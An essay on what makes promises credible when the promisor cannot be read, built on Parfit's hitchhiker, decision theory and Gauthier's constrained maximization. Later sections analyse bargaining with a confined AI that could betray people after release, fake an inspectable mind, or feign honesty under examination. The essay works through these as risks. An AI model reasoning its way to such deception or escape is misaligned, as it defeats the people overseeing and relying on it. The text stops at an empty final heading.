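# Credible promises from agents that cannot be predicted

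## Promises that nothing enforces

Parfit's hitchhiker is a thought experiment about a promise that the person making it will have no selfish reason to keep. A traveller stuck in a desert (the promisor) offers to pay a passing driver (the promisee) for a lift. Payment is due in town, when the traveller already has what he wanted and no court, contract or later meeting will make him pay. The driver reads faces well and will take him only if she believes him. Philosophers and decision theorists (who study how a rational agent should choose) use the case to ask what could make such an offer believable, and whether paying afterwards is rational.

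The case comes from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagines that his car breaks down in the desert at midnight and he stops the only other driver. He cannot pay on the spot, but he promises a great reward once they reach his home. If the other driver refuses, Parfit will lose only a night in the desert. He also supposes that he cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. Finally, he supposes that he is "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself.

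Later versions have higher stakes. In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the traveller is dying, the fare is $1,000 from a cash machine, death counts as a loss of $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. The Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* quotes an earlier version with a fare of $100, in which both parties are perfectly selfish and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist famous for reading facial expressions.

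The traveller gets no lift because he would not pay once he reached town. By then the driver could not take back the rescue, and paying would leave the traveller $1,000 poorer and gain him nothing. He knows what sort of person he is, so he can work this out while still in the desert, and if he says "I will pay", he is lying. The driver sees the lie, expects no fare, and drives on. Both would have been better off with the rescue and the payment than with neither.

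Parfit argued that the traveller could not simply decide, there and then, to pay. The traveller knows that he never acts against his own interest, so he knows that he will not pay, and nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. He needed a different disposition, meaning a standing tendency to act in a certain way in a certain situation. If he had been trustworthy, disposed to keep promises even when doing so is worse for him, the driver would have taken him home. Parfit was criticising the self-interest theory, the theory that each person has most reason to do whatever is best for himself. He argued that the case does not refute the theory but has the odd result that, by that theory, the traveller should make himself trustworthy if he can, although paying would still be irrational.

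### What decision theorists recommend

Whether the payment really is irrational depends on how one thinks an agent should evaluate its options, and the main schools disagree.

*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) defines causal decision theory as judging an act by what the agent can expect to bring about by doing it. Once the traveller is in town, paying would only lose him $1,000. A traveller who reasons this way would therefore keep the money once in town, foresees this in the desert, and dies there. He would gladly accept a binding arrangement beforehand that made refusing to pay impossible or worse than paying, because accepting it would cause his rescue, but the story doesn't offer him one.

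Evidential decision theorists judge an act by the evidence it provides, which roughly means by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. In the desert, the traveller would be very glad to learn that he is going to pay, since payers get lifts. But he makes the choice later, when he can see that he is in town and would learn from paying only that he is $1,000 poorer. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that he refuses as well, and that the driver leaves him behind for the same reason.

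Updateless or logical decision theorists choose the best policy, a rule set in advance for what to do in each possible situation, and keep to it even after learning which situation they are in. Functional decision theory is one worked-out member of this family, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) treats this "updatelessness" as one of its features. In Yudkowsky and Soares's formulation, the agent regards its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. In the hitchhiker's case, the function determines both what the traveller does in town and what he foresees himself doing while still in the desert, which shows on his face. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes the driver's prediction and the traveller's act as both depending on this function. If its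 output is to refuse to pay, the traveller never reaches town. So he pays, can truthfully say beforehand that he will, and gets the lift.

Suppose the driver's 99% accuracy holds for both honest and dishonest travellers. A traveller whose policy is to pay then loses $10,990 on average (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000), while one whose policy is to refuse loses $990,000 on average (0.99 × $1,000,000).

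Many people feel that paying is obviously right, but that feeling may be weak evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the case has the same structure as a puzzle with two transparent boxes. One box holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the other only if she foresaw that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 behind. Most people who consider this puzzle would take both boxes, which is equivalent to refusing to pay the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the hitchhiker's story appeals to people's moral feelings, since a traveller who refuses to pay betrays someone who saved his life. Their own argument for paying is that agents who predictably pay end up better off. Causal decision theorists reply that a situation can reward irrational people, and that once the boxes are full, taking the extra money is better. Functional decision theory also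 has a gap, which its inventors admit. The agent has to consider what would follow if a fixed function gave a different output from the one it gives. This supposition is logically impossible, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about it.

Parfit and the causal decision theorists agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that anyone about to meet such a driver would do well to become someone who pays. They disagree about whether the payment itself is rational, but that matters less for the question of credible promises.

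### A driver who cannot read faces

This argument depends on the driver's skill at reading faces. Suppose she has none. She hears the same "yes" from a traveller who will pay and from one who will not, so she gives each of them a lift with the same probability *q*. The traveller who will pay then loses *q* × $1,000 more on average than the one who will not, and gains nothing for it. The comparison of policies that favoured paying now favours refusing to pay, at least if she has no other sign of his intentions, and a driver who follows this reasoning will expect not to be paid. How accurately she must read faces for paying to be the better policy depends on the stakes.

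David Hume described this situation in the eighteenth century, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) quotes. Two neighbours grow corn, and one field ripens a day before the other. Both would profit from working the two fields together, but neither feels any kindness for the other. The farmer whose corn ripens later would have to help first, but expects no help in return and stays at home, so both lose their harvests. In game theory terms, the player who moves second does best by taking the help and giving none, whatever either player said beforehand. The player who moves first foresees this and declines to help, although both prefer mutual help to mutual neglect.

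Hume's example of the farmers also shows how a promisee judges a promisor whose intentions she cannot tell. She assumes he will do what anyone with his motives would do, and that is usually enough for her to reject his offer.

The driver needs to know whether she can have good enough reason to believe the offer to make acting on it worthwhile. An offer that meets this test is credible. The traveller needs a reason to give a sincere promise, one he intends at the time to keep, when an insincere one sounds exactly the same. Answering one question does not settle the other, because an accomplished liar can make a credible offer and an honest stranger can fail to. The same problem lies behind a debate about bargains between people and AI systems that began in late 2025 with Kaarel's *Honorable AI* (2025). The essay concedes that people would read such a system less well than Parfit's driver reads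 the traveller.

Threats have the same structure, since someone who makes a threat must also convince the other side that he will later do something that hurts him and no longer helps him. The subject here is offers, which the other side can turn down without being punished.

### What "cannot be predicted" means

The phrase covers three different situations, and a promise runs into different trouble in each.

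Most often, the other side cannot tell what the agent intends. The traveller may have made up his mind and know it, while the driver sees only a tired man saying "yes". Only the driver is uncertain, and more information would remove her uncertainty. The question of honesty is most pressing in this case, because the traveller knows something that the driver needs to know and cannot check.

An agent may instead act at random. Game theorists let players use a private randomising device to cooperate with some probability *p*. A traveller might plan to roll a ten-sided die in town and pay unless it shows a one. Neither he nor anyone else can be sure that he will pay, but he can still be honest by telling the driver the odds. If she believes him, she can value his promised $1,000 at $900. Yudkowsky and Soares make the related point that when an agent's choices are not fully determined, the randomness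 weakens the link between a prediction and the act but does not break it.

The agent may also not know what it will do. A traveller who has never been tested might not know whether he would hand over $1,000 to someone he will never see again. If the driver read his face, she would see only his doubt. She might even predict him better than he can, if she has carried many people like him. Kaarel gives a real example. Asked about making an enormous promise to imaginary aliens, Kaarel expected to be honest with them but doubted being able to reach a high enough probability of keeping the promise to make it truthfully. Better mind-reading would not help there, because the promisor lacks self-knowledge, or perhaps a settled character to know.

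An agent is transparent if others can read its intentions perfectly, translucent if they can read them imperfectly but better than chance, and opaque if they can do no better than chance. "Chance" has to mean the accuracy anyone could achieve without observing the agent. If nine travellers in ten pay, a driver who always predicts payment will be right nine times in ten without reading anyone. A traveller is opaque to her if nothing in his face, voice or manner lets her improve on that.

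Parfit's traveller is assumed to be transparent, but a traveller who faces a 99% lie detector is only translucent, because the detector is sometimes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the idea of transparency to David Gauthier. It notes that nobody thinks human beings are fully transparent, but that we often predict each other correctly, which suggests we are at least translucent. Firms and countries may be easier to read than individuals because they often have to deliberate in public before they act.

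Some game theorists use "translucency" a little differently. In one model in *Translucent Players* (2016), it means how strongly a player believes that he is transparent. The player may be wrong about what others see, but a traveller who wrongly thinks that his blushes give him away has as much motive to be honest as one whose blushes really do.

All these definitions concern intentions, which agents may not act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why anyone should expect a player to carry out an intention, even a visible one, if the player would benefit from ignoring it. Parfit's driver avoids this problem because the traveller's fixed character connects what he intends to what he will do, but most people who receive a promise have no such assurance.

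### From wanting to doing

Between a traveller's wish to be trustworthy and the money in the driver's hand lie several steps, and he can fail at any of them. He may want to be a promise-keeper, say that he will pay, mean it, be able to do it, and do it. Each of these can come apart from the next:

- He wants to be someone who keeps such promises, but he doubts himself and will not lie, so he never says that he will pay.
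- He says that he will pay, having already planned to slip away at the first traffic light.
- He means every word, and finds in town that the bank has frozen his account.
- He has the cash in his pocket, decides that $1,000 is a lot for an hour's drive, and walks off.

The driver hears his promise, but she is paid only if he later keeps it. If she is skilled at reading faces, she can also tell whether he means it, but she still has to infer whether he will keep it.

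The order of the list is not strict. A traveller can make a false promise in the desert and then pay out of shame, though he never meant to. Ability also matters earlier than its place in the list suggests, because it includes power over oneself as well as having the money. Kaarel distinguishes wanting to be honourable towards those who cannot read you from saying that you are and meaning it, because a person might lack the skill in self-modification or self-control to become like that. Self-modification means deliberately changing one's own dispositions, values or workings so that one will act differently later. Someone who knows that he lacks the skill is in the position of Parfit's traveller. He may want very much to mean his promise, but he cannot, because he foresees that he will refuse to keep it. The same obstacle arises in the toxin puzzle, where a prize goes to anyone who can form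 the intention to drink an unpleasant liquid, whether or not they later drink it.

A traveller who overestimates his own reliability does not face this obstacle. He believes that he will pay, so he can promise sincerely, and even a driver who could read intentions perfectly would detect no deceit. She would drive him to town, and he might still not pay her.

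## How well the other side must be able to read you

The traveller has a selfish reason to be honest only if the driver treats honest travellers better than dishonest ones. The driver can do this without being a good judge of character, and a short calculation shows how accurate she needs to be.

### The traveller's threshold

Let the rescue be worth *V* to the traveller and let the fare cost him *c*. Suppose that the driver rescues a traveller who will pay with probability *p*, and one who will not pay with probability *q*. A payer can expect *p*(*V* − *c*), since he owes the fare only if she rescues him. A non-payer can expect *qV*. Being a payer is therefore the better policy when

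*p*(*V* − *c*) > *qV*, or equivalently *q* < *p*(1 − *c*/*V*).

If a rescue is worth $1,000, the fare is $100 and the driver stops for 60% of payers, a payer can expect 0.6 × $900 = $540. A non-payer, who would keep the full $1,000, does worse than that only if the driver stops for fewer than 54% of non-payers. Being a payer can therefore still be the better policy when the driver misjudges just over half of the non-payers she meets.

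When *p* equals *q*, as it does for the driver who cannot read faces, honesty is a pure cost of *pc*, or $60 here.

An equivalent form of the threshold is (*p* − *q*)/*p* > *c*/*V*. The left side is the proportion by which dishonesty cuts the traveller's chance of a lift, and the right side is the fare as a share of what the lift is worth. The table gives examples. Its last column assumes a driver who is equally accurate at recognising payers and non-payers, and who stops only for those she takes to be payers.

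| Fare as a share of the rescue's value | Highest *q* at which honesty pays, if *p* = 0.6 | Accuracy the driver needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.599 | 50.03% |
| 10% | 0.54 | 52.6% |
| 50% | 0.30 | 66.7% |
| 90% | 0.06 | 90.9% |

The version of the story with a dying traveller and a $1,000 fare belongs in the top row. The driver in that story detects lies with 99% accuracy, but accuracy barely above chance would be enough.

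The same calculation limits what a self-interested traveller can credibly offer. If the driver stops for 60% of payers and 50% of non-payers, the traveller has a reason to be honest only about fares below a sixth of the rescue's value, or about $167. The driver might believe an offer of $150, but she should not believe an offer of $300, even if she can see that he has the money.

### Constrained maximizers

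In the hitchhiker's case only one party makes a promise. In *Morals by Agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) studied agreements in which each side can cheat the other, so each needs to read the other. He was responding to Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, where a character called the Foole argues that it is reasonable to break an agreement whenever breaking it is to one's advantage. Gauthier wanted an answer to the Foole that did not depend, as Hobbes's did, on a sovereign who punishes offenders.

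Gauthier compared two kinds of people. A straightforward maximizer always does what is best for himself given what others are doing, so he keeps an agreement only when that is best for him. A constrained maximizer keeps fair and mutually beneficial agreements with people she expects to keep them too, even when she could gain by cheating. When she meets someone she takes for a straightforward maximizer, she behaves as he does. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, stresses that under Gauthier's definition she decides whether to cooperate by comparing what she expects from it with what she would get if nobody cooperated, not with what she would get by cheating.

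Gauthier then asked which kind of person does better. He gave a value of 1 to cheating someone who cooperates, *u″* to mutual cooperation, *u′* to mutual non-cooperation, and 0 to cooperating with someone who cheats, with 0 < *u′* < *u″* < 1. A share *r* of the population are constrained maximizers. The examples below use *u′* = 1/3, *u″* = 2/3 and *r* = 1/2.

Whether a constrained maximizer does better than a straightforward one depends on whether people can recognise each other's dispositions. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (Esmaeili, 2021) shows this with two calculations taken from Gauthier. Suppose first that a person's disposition makes no difference to how others treat him. A straightforward maximizer then gets 1 from the half of the population who cooperate and 1/3 from the rest, an average of 2/3. A constrained maximizer gets 2/3 from the cooperators and, if she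 protects herself from the others, 1/3 from them, an average of 1/2. Now suppose that everyone is transparent. Nobody cooperates with the straightforward maximizer, so his average falls to 1/3, while the constrained maximizer's stays at 1/2.

Real people are somewhere in between, and for them Gauthier introduced two probabilities. When two constrained maximizers meet, *p* is the chance that they recognise each other and cooperate. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, *q* is the chance that she fails to recognise him while he recognises her, so that he exploits her. (These letters play much the same parts as in the hitchhiker's case, but they now describe meetings between two people who are each reading the other.)

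A constrained maximizer starts from the value of non-cooperation, *u′*. With probability *rp* she meets one of her own kind and they recognise each other, which gains her *u″* − *u′*. With probability (1 − *r*)*q* a straightforward maximizer exploits her, and she loses the whole of *u′*. Her expected value is

*u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*.

A straightforward maximizer also starts from *u′*. With probability *rq* he finds a victim and gains 1 − *u′*, so his expected value is

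*u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*).

Her value is larger than his when

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/[*r*(*u″* − *u′*)].

Esmaeili quotes this condition from Gauthier. The first term on the right compares the gain from cheating with the gain from cooperating. The second reflects the losses that straightforward maximizers inflict, which grow as such maximizers become more common. In the example the terms are 2 and 1, so *p* must be more than three times *q*. If constrained maximizers recognise each other 60% of the time, cheats must succeed against them less than 20% of the time. That is much stricter than the hitchhiker's 54%, partly because cheating here gains twice as much as cooperating, and partly because an honest person can now become a victim.

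Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, explains that constrained maximizers don't need to be as good at recognising each other when there are more of them. With the example's payoffs, *p*/*q* must exceed 11 if they make up a tenth of the population, but only about 2.1 if they make up nine tenths. However common they are, *p*/*q* must still exceed the first term, which doesn't depend on *r* and is always greater than 1 because cheating a cooperator is worth more than cooperating with one.

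For that reason, the condition fails whenever *p* equals *q*, regardless of the payoffs or how honest the population is. If *p* and *q* are both 0.5 in the example, the constrained maximizer's gains and losses cancel out and she gets 1/3, while the straightforward maximizer gets 1/2.

People who cannot read each other at all may be even worse off. Suppose constrained maximizers cannot tell who is who, and each independently trusts half of the strangers she meets. Straightforward maximizers then exploit a constrained maximizer in half of their meetings with her, but two constrained maximizers both cooperate in only a quarter of their meetings, so *p* is half of *q*.

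Gauthier noticed that being readable also has a drawback. If others can see that someone will honour any agreement that leaves her slightly better off than no agreement, they will offer her agreements that leave her only slightly better off. A driver who saw that the traveller would honour a promise of any size could demand nearly everything the rescue was worth to the traveller. Gauthier therefore recommended narrow compliance, a disposition to cooperate only on terms that are nearly fair and that leave little mutual gain unclaimed.

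### Seeming trustworthy

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit argues that a straightforward maximizer who looked like a constrained one would do better than a real constrained maximizer, an objection he had already made to an early version of Gauthier's theory. A person who seemed trustworthy but was really prudent (Parfit's word for straightforwardly self-interested) would get into all the same agreements and could break them whenever that was to their advantage. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent for this. They would sometimes fail to hide their real intentions while negotiating, so on balance they would do better to be trustworthy. According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier developed the idea of translucency in response to Parfit's criticism, because the early version had assumed that people could see clearly what kind of person they were dealing with.

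Gauthier's reply is a claim about how well human beings can lie, and it could be true of most people but not of a talented few. A perfect mimic is treated the same as an honest person, which raises *q* to the level of *p*. For an opaque agent, *q* already equals *p*. Gauthier's reply therefore gives such an agent no reason to be honest, and it gives no reassurance to a promisee who knows that the agent is opaque.

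Gauthier had more to say about detection. In a passage that Esmaeili quotes, he argued that people who want the benefits of cooperation must develop their ability to tell who is sincere, and that neglecting this ability is what is really irrational. This is sensible advice for a driver whose passengers give themselves away in small signs she has not yet learned to notice. It does not help her with passengers who give no signs. Practice could also make the liars better. (Experiments that test how well strangers can spot a cooperator come later, as does the different account of promising that Gauthier gave in later work, based on assurances.)

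Parfit also raised an objection about timing. Gauthier held that if it is in someone's interest to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit imagined two people on a desert island, both transparent. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb to enslave the other, who protects his freedom by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to kill them both unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's early view, the other man would be rational to refuse and die, because he had good reason to acquire his disposition.

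Gauthier later added that the agent must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made his life go better. Parfit replied with a case in which ignoring threats had once saved the man's life. The condition is then met, so on Gauthier's view the man should still let himself be blown up over a coconut. A more plausible rule would require the disposition to benefit the agent when he acts on it, but that removes the case for keeping promises. The traveller's trustworthiness helps him in the desert and costs him money in town, so he would do best to be trustworthy while the driver is looking at him and then untrustworthy just long enough to leave without paying.

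The driver also has to judge whether he could drop his intention once he reaches town. If she can see only what he sincerely intends in the desert, *p* and *q* measure how well she detects lies, but not the risk that he will break his promise. Gauthier compared lasting dispositions, for which the risk that he is lying and the risk that he will break his promise are the same.

### When both sides choose

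Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improved Gauthier's calculation by working out which values the recognition probabilities can take and by allowing for accidental exploitation, which Gauthier had set aside. This happens when one constrained maximizer trusts another who has mistaken her for a cheat. Franssen concluded that even the improved argument did not show constrained maximization to be a rational choice. The argument applies only to a single person choosing how to behave on entering a population of people who simply follow rules. When two rational people meet and both are choosing, both will choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions.

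Mintoff discusses a related inconsistency. Gauthier's agents take into account that others are responding to them when they decide whether to cooperate, but they treat everyone else's disposition as fixed when they choose their own. This is why *r* is a constant in the formula. But if being constrained became less attractive, *r* would fall, which would make being constrained even less attractive.

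The hitchhiker's threshold has the same limitation, because it treats *p* and *q* as fixed habits of the driver. That is reasonable for one traveller on a road used by many others. It is less reasonable if the driver knows exactly how travellers reason, since she will then stop more or less often depending on how many of them she expects to be honest.

Mintoff describes another difficulty, which promises made in exchange for help avoid. Suppose two constrained maximizers meet, each willing to cooperate if the other will, and each knows this about the other. That doesn't determine what they will do, because each may wait for the other. Defining a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with constrained maximizers would also be circular. One remedy Mintoff considers, from the philosopher Richmond Campbell, is to look for a different trait, a readiness to return cooperation when moving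 second. The traveller moves second, because he is already in town when he decides whether to pay. The driver therefore has to detect whether he will pay once she has helped, which can be defined without circularity.

In *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996), Joseph Heath corrects Gauthier's earlier claim that constrained maximizers do better because they have some chance of cooperating while straightforward maximizers have none. That chance must be large enough to outweigh the losses from occasionally being exploited. Heath also adds a requirement that Gauthier understated. People must be able to detect each other's dispositions, and how well each person can do so must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

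In the desert, a driver who reads faces very well but looks half asleep gives the traveller no reason to be honest, because he does not know she can catch him lying. She will still avoid many of the cheats, but she will meet more of them than if her skill were well known.

Gauthier's theory also needs a way to exclude cheats once people have spotted them. Uzan-Milofsky complains that Gauthier left this out, and gives the example of athletes who have agreed not to take steroids. An athlete who suspects one rival of cheating cannot take steroids against that rival alone, only against everyone or no one. If people had to build a costly system to exclude cheats, they would have replaced Hobbes's costly enforcement with something similar. Parfit's driver has an easier task, because she can exclude a traveller she distrusts by driving on.

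### Believing that others can see through you

If common knowledge matters because it shapes what the promisor expects, his expectation alone might be enough. The economic model in *Translucent Players*, by Valerio Capraro and Joseph Halpern, uses this idea. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player can pay a cost *c* to give the other a larger benefit *b*. If a change of plan stays hidden, as is usually assumed, each player does better by keeping the money, whatever the other does.

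Capraro and Halpern suppose that a player intends to cooperate and considers switching. He believes that the other player would notice the switch with probability *α* and would then defect too. He also believes that, if nothing gives him away, the other player will cooperate with probability *β*. Cooperating brings him *βb* − *c* on average. Switching brings him (1 − *α*)*βb*, since he saves the cost but reduces his chance of receiving the benefit. Cooperating is at least as good when

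*αβb* ≥ *c*.

A player who thinks the other is as likely to cooperate as not should cooperate if the benefit is ten times the cost and he believes the chance of being caught, *α*, is at least 20%. If the benefit is only twice the cost, he should cooperate only if he is certain of being caught. If *α* is zero, he should defect, as in the standard theory.

The traveller's threshold can take the same form. Suppose he believes that the driver would detect a false promise with probability *α* and leave him there, and would otherwise treat him as she treats an honest man. Then *q* equals (1 − *α*)*p*, and he does better by being honest when *α* is greater than *c*/*V*. If the fare is $100 and the rescue is worth $1,000 to him, he only has to believe that the chance of detection is above 10%. His estimate of how likely she is to stop, which corresponds to *β*, doesn't affect the threshold because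 he pays only if she stops.

A mistaken belief that others can read you works as well as a true one, so Capraro and Halpern can use the model to explain why people cooperate with strangers in anonymous computer experiments, where nobody can see anyone's face. They suggest that people form the habit in everyday life of assuming others can read them, and keep it in the laboratory, where the assumption is no longer true. *Translucent Players* cites findings by Thomas Gilovich and colleagues that people overestimate how easily others can detect their lies and their disgust. Other studies found that pictures of watching eyes make people give more to a common fund and drop less litter.

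This evidence is indirect. Capraro and Halpern did not know how large *α* is for real people, and they called for experiments to test whether people believe they are translucent. They also acknowledged that a rival theory, in which players care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, predicts the same patterns in the games they studied.

Their model creates a problem for promises. It predicts that a player who already knows what the other has done will defect, because he has nothing to lose by being seen through. Capraro and Halpern see this in an experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, in which 90% of people defected when they knew the other player's choice and 63% when they did not. The traveller in town, like the 90%, knows what the other has done. While the driver was deciding, his belief that she could read him gave him a reason to intend to pay. Once she has driven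 him home, that belief no longer gives him a reason to pay, unless the intention he formed in the desert still influences him.

A promisee also takes a risk if she relies on an agent overestimating how readable it is. The agent may be honest for years, but only until it discovers its mistake. If it has studied its own workings or told a few undetected lies, it may never make that mistake.

### A promisee who guesses

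The case where *p* equals *q* is central to an argument against bargaining with powerful AI systems. Suppose people have confined an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If they let it out, it could take control of everything within reach. It promises them half of the universe for its release. They inspect its code, cannot follow most of it, and estimate a 50% chance that it will keep its word. On that estimate, releasing it would bring them a quarter of the universe on average. They expect less from the AI that a competitor is about to release, so they accept.

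People would have arrived at the same 50% for an AI that was planning to betray them, because they could not tell the two apart. When the AI later looks back, it finds that betrayal would not have made its release less likely and would get it twice as many paperclips. By the traveller's threshold, with a fare of half what release is worth, honesty is better for the AI only if people would release a treacherous AI less than half as often as an honest one, and they would release both equally often.

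An AI that follows functional decision theory would pay Parfit's driver because her decision to give it a ride depends on its policy. It has no reason to pay the people releasing it, who are more like a machine that gives everyone the same answer.

The argument does not prove that the 50% estimate is wrong. If half of all such AIs were honest by character, whatever they stood to gain, then 50% would be right, and a promisee could still do well on average without being able to read any of them. But she could not count on her own decision to make any of them honest. She would have no grounds for the estimate if the AI cared only about paperclips.

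If an AI in this position could be released only by making its mind easy to inspect, it would have a reason to do so, but a stronger reason to make its mind merely look easy to inspect. An argument for its honesty should not change the promisee's opinion if a treacherous AI could offer the same argument equally well. If she understands most of the AI's mind but not all of it, the part she doesn't understand could contain something that later overrides the promise.

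An agent that must adopt a single policy without knowing whom it will face can have reason to be honest even towards people who cannot read it. If one driver in ten reads travellers perfectly, and the other nine cannot read them at all and stop for 60% of everybody, then 64% of payers and 54% of non-payers get a lift. With a $100 fare and a rescue worth $1,000, a payer can expect $576 and a non-payer $540, so the few skilled drivers give travellers a reason to pay every driver.

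This protection disappears if the traveller can tell the drivers apart, because he can then pay the skilled ones and cheat the rest, for an expected $630. An AI might do this deliberately by hiding something in its workings that only a very capable reader would find, and keeping its promises only to those who find it. The protection would also be weak if the unskilled promisees had most of what the agent wanted, because the few who could read the agent would have little to withhold.

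Critics of such bargains also argue that anyone who understood an AI well enough to verify a conditional promise could probably use that understanding to build an AI that did good things without a bargain. This is a strong argument against making an untrustworthy AI in order to trade with it. The argument is weaker for someone who, like the driver, meets an agent she did not make and cannot alter.

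### Searching for a rare honest agent

A promisee might look for an agent that is already honest instead of trying to give one a reason to be. The proposal that opened the debate in late 2025 takes this approach. Its supporters would generate many candidate AIs of about human ability, examine each one, reject any whose honesty was in doubt, and make the offer to one that passed. The examination might include the candidate's record of keeping promises and what it has written about cases like the hitchhiker.

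How well the other side must be able to read you depends on how rare suitable candidates are. The proposal's rough lower estimate is one in ten billion (10⁻¹⁰) for human-level creatures drawn at random from planets where such creatures evolve. This estimate combines two guesses, that at least one such planet in a hundred would produce creatures with as much integrity as humans, and that at least a hundred living people, about one in 10⁸, would keep an enormous promise to aliens. The calculation that follows works for any figure.

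Suppose the examiners test ten billion candidates and never reject a suitable one. On average, one suitable candidate passes. If they wrongly pass one unsuitable candidate in a million, which would be extraordinarily accurate for a test of character, about 10,000 unsuitable candidates pass as well. A candidate who passed then has about a one in 10,000 chance of being suitable. To raise that chance to 50%, the examiners must wrongly pass no more than one unsuitable candidate in ten billion, and to raise it to 99%, no more than about one in a trillion. If they also reject nine out of ten suitable candidates, which they might if they turn away everyone they doubt, these maximum error rates become ten times smaller.

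For comparison, suppose nine in ten travellers pay their drivers. If a driver trusted every honest traveller and wrongly trusted one cheat in ten, about 99% of the people she trusted would pay her. She would do this well despite being a far worse judge than the examiners, because a much larger share of the people she meets are honest.

Honesty is harder to test in candidates who know about the test. An AI that works out that people are looking for an honest agent, and will give that agent enormous power, has a strong reason to pretend to be honest. The proposal is to discard the whole population if the examiners can tell that any candidate has worked this out. Gauthier's theory needs the opposite, because its agents have a reason to be honest only if they know how well others can read them. An examiner who wants agents that are honest without such a reason learns most from candidates who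 don't think they are being watched.

Training AIs to pass the examination would mostly produce AIs that are good at passing it. A better approach is to increase the share of candidates that are honest. If one candidate in a thousand were suitable and examiners wrongly passed one in a thousand, an AI that passed would have about even odds of being suitable. According to the proposal, raising that share is the main problem, ahead of building a better test, and nobody yet knows how to make even one suitable AI.

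## Being believed without being read

A driver who cannot read faces may still profit from carrying strangers. Suppose the fare is $100 and each trip costs her $20 in fuel and time. If a share *s* of her passengers pay, she makes an average of 100*s* − 20 dollars a trip, so she profits if more than 20% of them pay. If 30% pay, she makes an average of $10 a trip, even though she thinks each passenger probably won't pay.

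An offer can therefore be credible even when the promisee thinks the promisor will probably break his word. How likely he must be to keep it depends on what she risks and what she might gain. A driver who charges $100 for trips that cost her $90 would need more than 90% of her passengers to pay.

The share of travellers who pay may fall, however, because by the traveller's threshold each honest traveller would do better to cheat a driver who cannot tell travellers apart. Suppose 60% of travellers pay at first, and one payer in ten stops paying each year. After ten years 20.9% still pay, and drivers make about 92 cents a trip. After eleven years 18.8% pay, and drivers lose $1.17 a trip. Once drivers notice, they stop for nobody, and the remaining honest travellers lose lifts worth $900 to them after the fare. One unpaid fare hardly changes the share, so no single cheat causes this.

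Raising the fare may make matters worse. At $200, drivers break even if only 10% of travellers pay, but the increase costs cheats nothing, while some honest travellers may refuse the ride and spend the night in the desert. A driver should therefore be wary of a traveller who offers $5,000 without haggling. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes a similar process, in which buyers who cannot judge used cars offer an average price and the owners of good cars stop selling.

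### What the words "I will pay" add

The driver could ask each traveller whether he will pay. Game theorists call the answer cheap talk, because the traveller loses nothing by giving it and the driver cannot verify it.

Cheap talk can be informative if the two sides want nearly the same thing. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed this in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), with a model in which one person knows a fact and another acts on what he tells her. Suppose the traveller knows how much water he needs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The driver wants to give him exactly that much, but he would like 0.05 more. If she believed any precise figure he named, he would exaggerate. But he can truthfully tell her which of three ranges his need falls in: below 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47, or above 0.47. (These figures assume that all levels of need are equally likely and that both people's losses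 grow with the square of the error.) To exaggerate, he would now have to claim the next range up, which would get him more water than he wants. The more his wishes differ from hers, the fewer ranges he can credibly distinguish. If he wants 0.25 more than he needs, she can learn nothing from what he says.

In *Cheap Talk* (1996), Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin offer two tests for statements about what the speaker will do. The first is whether the speaker would want to do what he said if the listener believed him. The second is whether he would want her to believe it only if it were true. When two friends are trying to meet, "I'll be at the station" passes both tests. A selfish traveller's "I will pay" fails both, because he does best by taking the lift and keeping the money, and he wants the driver to believe him whether or not he plans to pay.

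Payers and cheats therefore both promise to pay. If 30% of travellers are payers, 30% of those who promise are payers too, so the driver learns nothing about whether the traveller will pay. The promise is still useful because it settles how much he owes and where he will hand it over. The driver would also learn something about whether he will pay if some cheats disliked lying enough to stay silent, as laboratory experiments on promises suggest some people do.

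### Betting on a group

If words don't help, the driver can look for a group of travellers with a good record. Lenders and insurers do this when they judge a customer by how similar customers have behaved. This fails when the people who ask for help differ from the people in the record. Suppose 60% of a town's residents would pay for a lift, but the cheats get stranded without money three times as often as the others. Then only a third of the town's hitchhikers would pay. If the cheats get stranded nine times as often, only 14% would pay, and the driver loses money by giving lifts there even though most residents are honest.

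A group can protect its record if its members suffer for each other's cheating. The economic historian Avner Greif has described how medieval European towns did this. If a merchant defaulted abroad and his town would not pay the debt, the foreign court could seize goods from any of his fellow townsmen there. Each town then had a reason to discipline its merchants, and a lender only needed to know where a merchant came from.

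None of this helps with an agent that has no obvious peers, because its promisee doesn't know which group's record to use.

### Meeting again

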